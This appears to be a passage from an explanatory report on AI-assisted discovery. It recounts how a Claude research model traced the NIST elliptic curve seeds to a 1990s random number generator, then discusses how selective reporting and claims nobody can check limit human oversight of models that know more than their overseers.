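The US standards agency NIST published five such curves in 2000. For each one it also published a seed, a 160-bit number that determines *b* through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. The scrambling kept anyone from choosing *b* directly, but someone could still have tried many seeds and kept one that gave a weak curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and that many cryptographers already suspected the agency of putting a backdoor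 in another standard.

The best lead came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had produced the seeds. He recalled hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but had forgotten the exact words. He tried every similar phrase he could think of, and none worked. In 2023, after Solinas had died, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda published *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, asking password crackers to find the phrase. He warned that the recollections might be wrong in some details, but every variant he suggested still started from a hashed sentence. Some Anthropic employees had also searched for the phrase.

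*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the phrase. Claude had the answer in under half an hour. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes the method. Claude guessed that the seeds came from a random number generator in the standard software libraries of the 1990s, and wrote a program to look for traces of one. In some related seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which would happen by chance only once in 5,810 times. This pointed to a generator called lrand48, which outputs 31 bits at a time.

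The generator works by repeating a simple calculation,

next state = (*A* × current state + *C*) mod 2^48

where *A* and *C* are fixed. The calculation can also be run in reverse. The seeds of the five NIST curves consist of 20 bytes each, and each byte reveals only 8 bits of a 48-bit state. Together they reveal 160 bits, which is more than enough to work out the state with a standard algorithm. Claude then ran the generator backwards to its starting point, which turned out to be a clock reading. All five seeds, and five more from a related standard, trace back to times between May 1997 and April 1998.

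Anyone can check this by setting the generator to the right second and running it forward. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) did so with a program he wrote. For P-256, the most widely used curve, the starting time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and each of the ten seeds appears among the first 10,000 candidates after its starting time. That gives fewer than a trillion possible outputs, out of about 10^48 possible 160-bit numbers, so a seed from any other source would have less than one chance in 10^36 of matching.

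The check shows where the seeds came from but doesn't fully explain why the NSA chose them. The agency skipped some usable seeds that the generator produced, including the 876th candidate for P-256, and nobody has found the reason. Valsorda therefore calculated how much choice the NSA could have had. Someone free to pick any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 usable candidates would have had about 2^30 options (roughly a billion). The most specific attack that critics had proposed relied on about 2^70 options, roughly a trillion times as many.

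As with the Erdős problems, intent was harder to establish than correctness. Cook regards the curves as cleared of suspicion. Antipov (2026) is more careful, noting in the Russian article *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ* ("Claude solved the mystery of the NSA's numbers in half an hour") that the finding doesn't prove mathematically that nobody looked for a hidden property.

The generator is part of a common software standard and many programmers could have tested it, so Claude did not need rare knowledge for this. Claude may have succeeded because it knows about many kinds of old software, or because nobody had told it about the joke. One case isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Cook also points out that the search took a lot of brute force, which a model can do quickly once it has the right idea.

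### Which cases people report

In all of these cases, the model had a large advantage, and people could confirm the central claim fairly easily by reading the cited paper, running Lean or rerunning the generator. The same was true when physicists retraced their calculations after GPT-6 Astra disagreed with them. These cases resemble the imaginary Field D, where a machine can check the answers, and they are good evidence that a model can have a large knowledge advantage over its overseers without causing many uncaught errors.

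Published cases are poor evidence of how often models find what specialists missed, because people can't report a discovery they can't confirm. Suppose a model makes 100 surprising claims in each of two fields, and 30 in each are true. In the first field, a specialist can check a claim in an hour, so people confirm the 30 true claims, write about the best ones and discard the other 70. In the second, nobody can check any of the claims, so there is no discovery to report, but anyone who trusts the model will still accept 70 false claims. A reader who knew only the published cases would learn nothing about the second field, where oversight had failed.

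In some of the cases that Bubeck and colleagues describe, specialists could check the model's answer only because they already knew the correct one. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, it replied that there were none beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca knew this was wrong because he had found three in his own recent work. After he gave the model a simpler version of the equation as a warm-up, it found all three symmetries of the original. A physicist who hadn't already done the calculation might have accepted the first reply.

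In another case, GPT-5 Pro suggested an explanation for an immune-cell experiment that had puzzled Derya Unutmaz's laboratory for several years. It also predicted that a brief chemical treatment would make a type of engineered immune cell better at killing cancer cells. The laboratory could confirm the prediction at once, without new laboratory work, because it had already done that experiment but not published the result.

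Failures are also missing from most accounts. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", so nobody can calculate a success rate. Partly on Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues published Aletheia's 137 flawed answers along with its 13 successes. Reporting only the successes would have made Aletheia look far more reliable than it was. Feng and colleagues add that stories of AI speeding up science usually leave out the hours people spend checking wrong answers and looking for earlier work.

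FrontierMath Erdős deals with unreported failures by fixing the list of problems in advance and reporting every result. But a fixed list can include only questions whose answers someone or something can check, so it doesn't help with discoveries that nobody can confirm.
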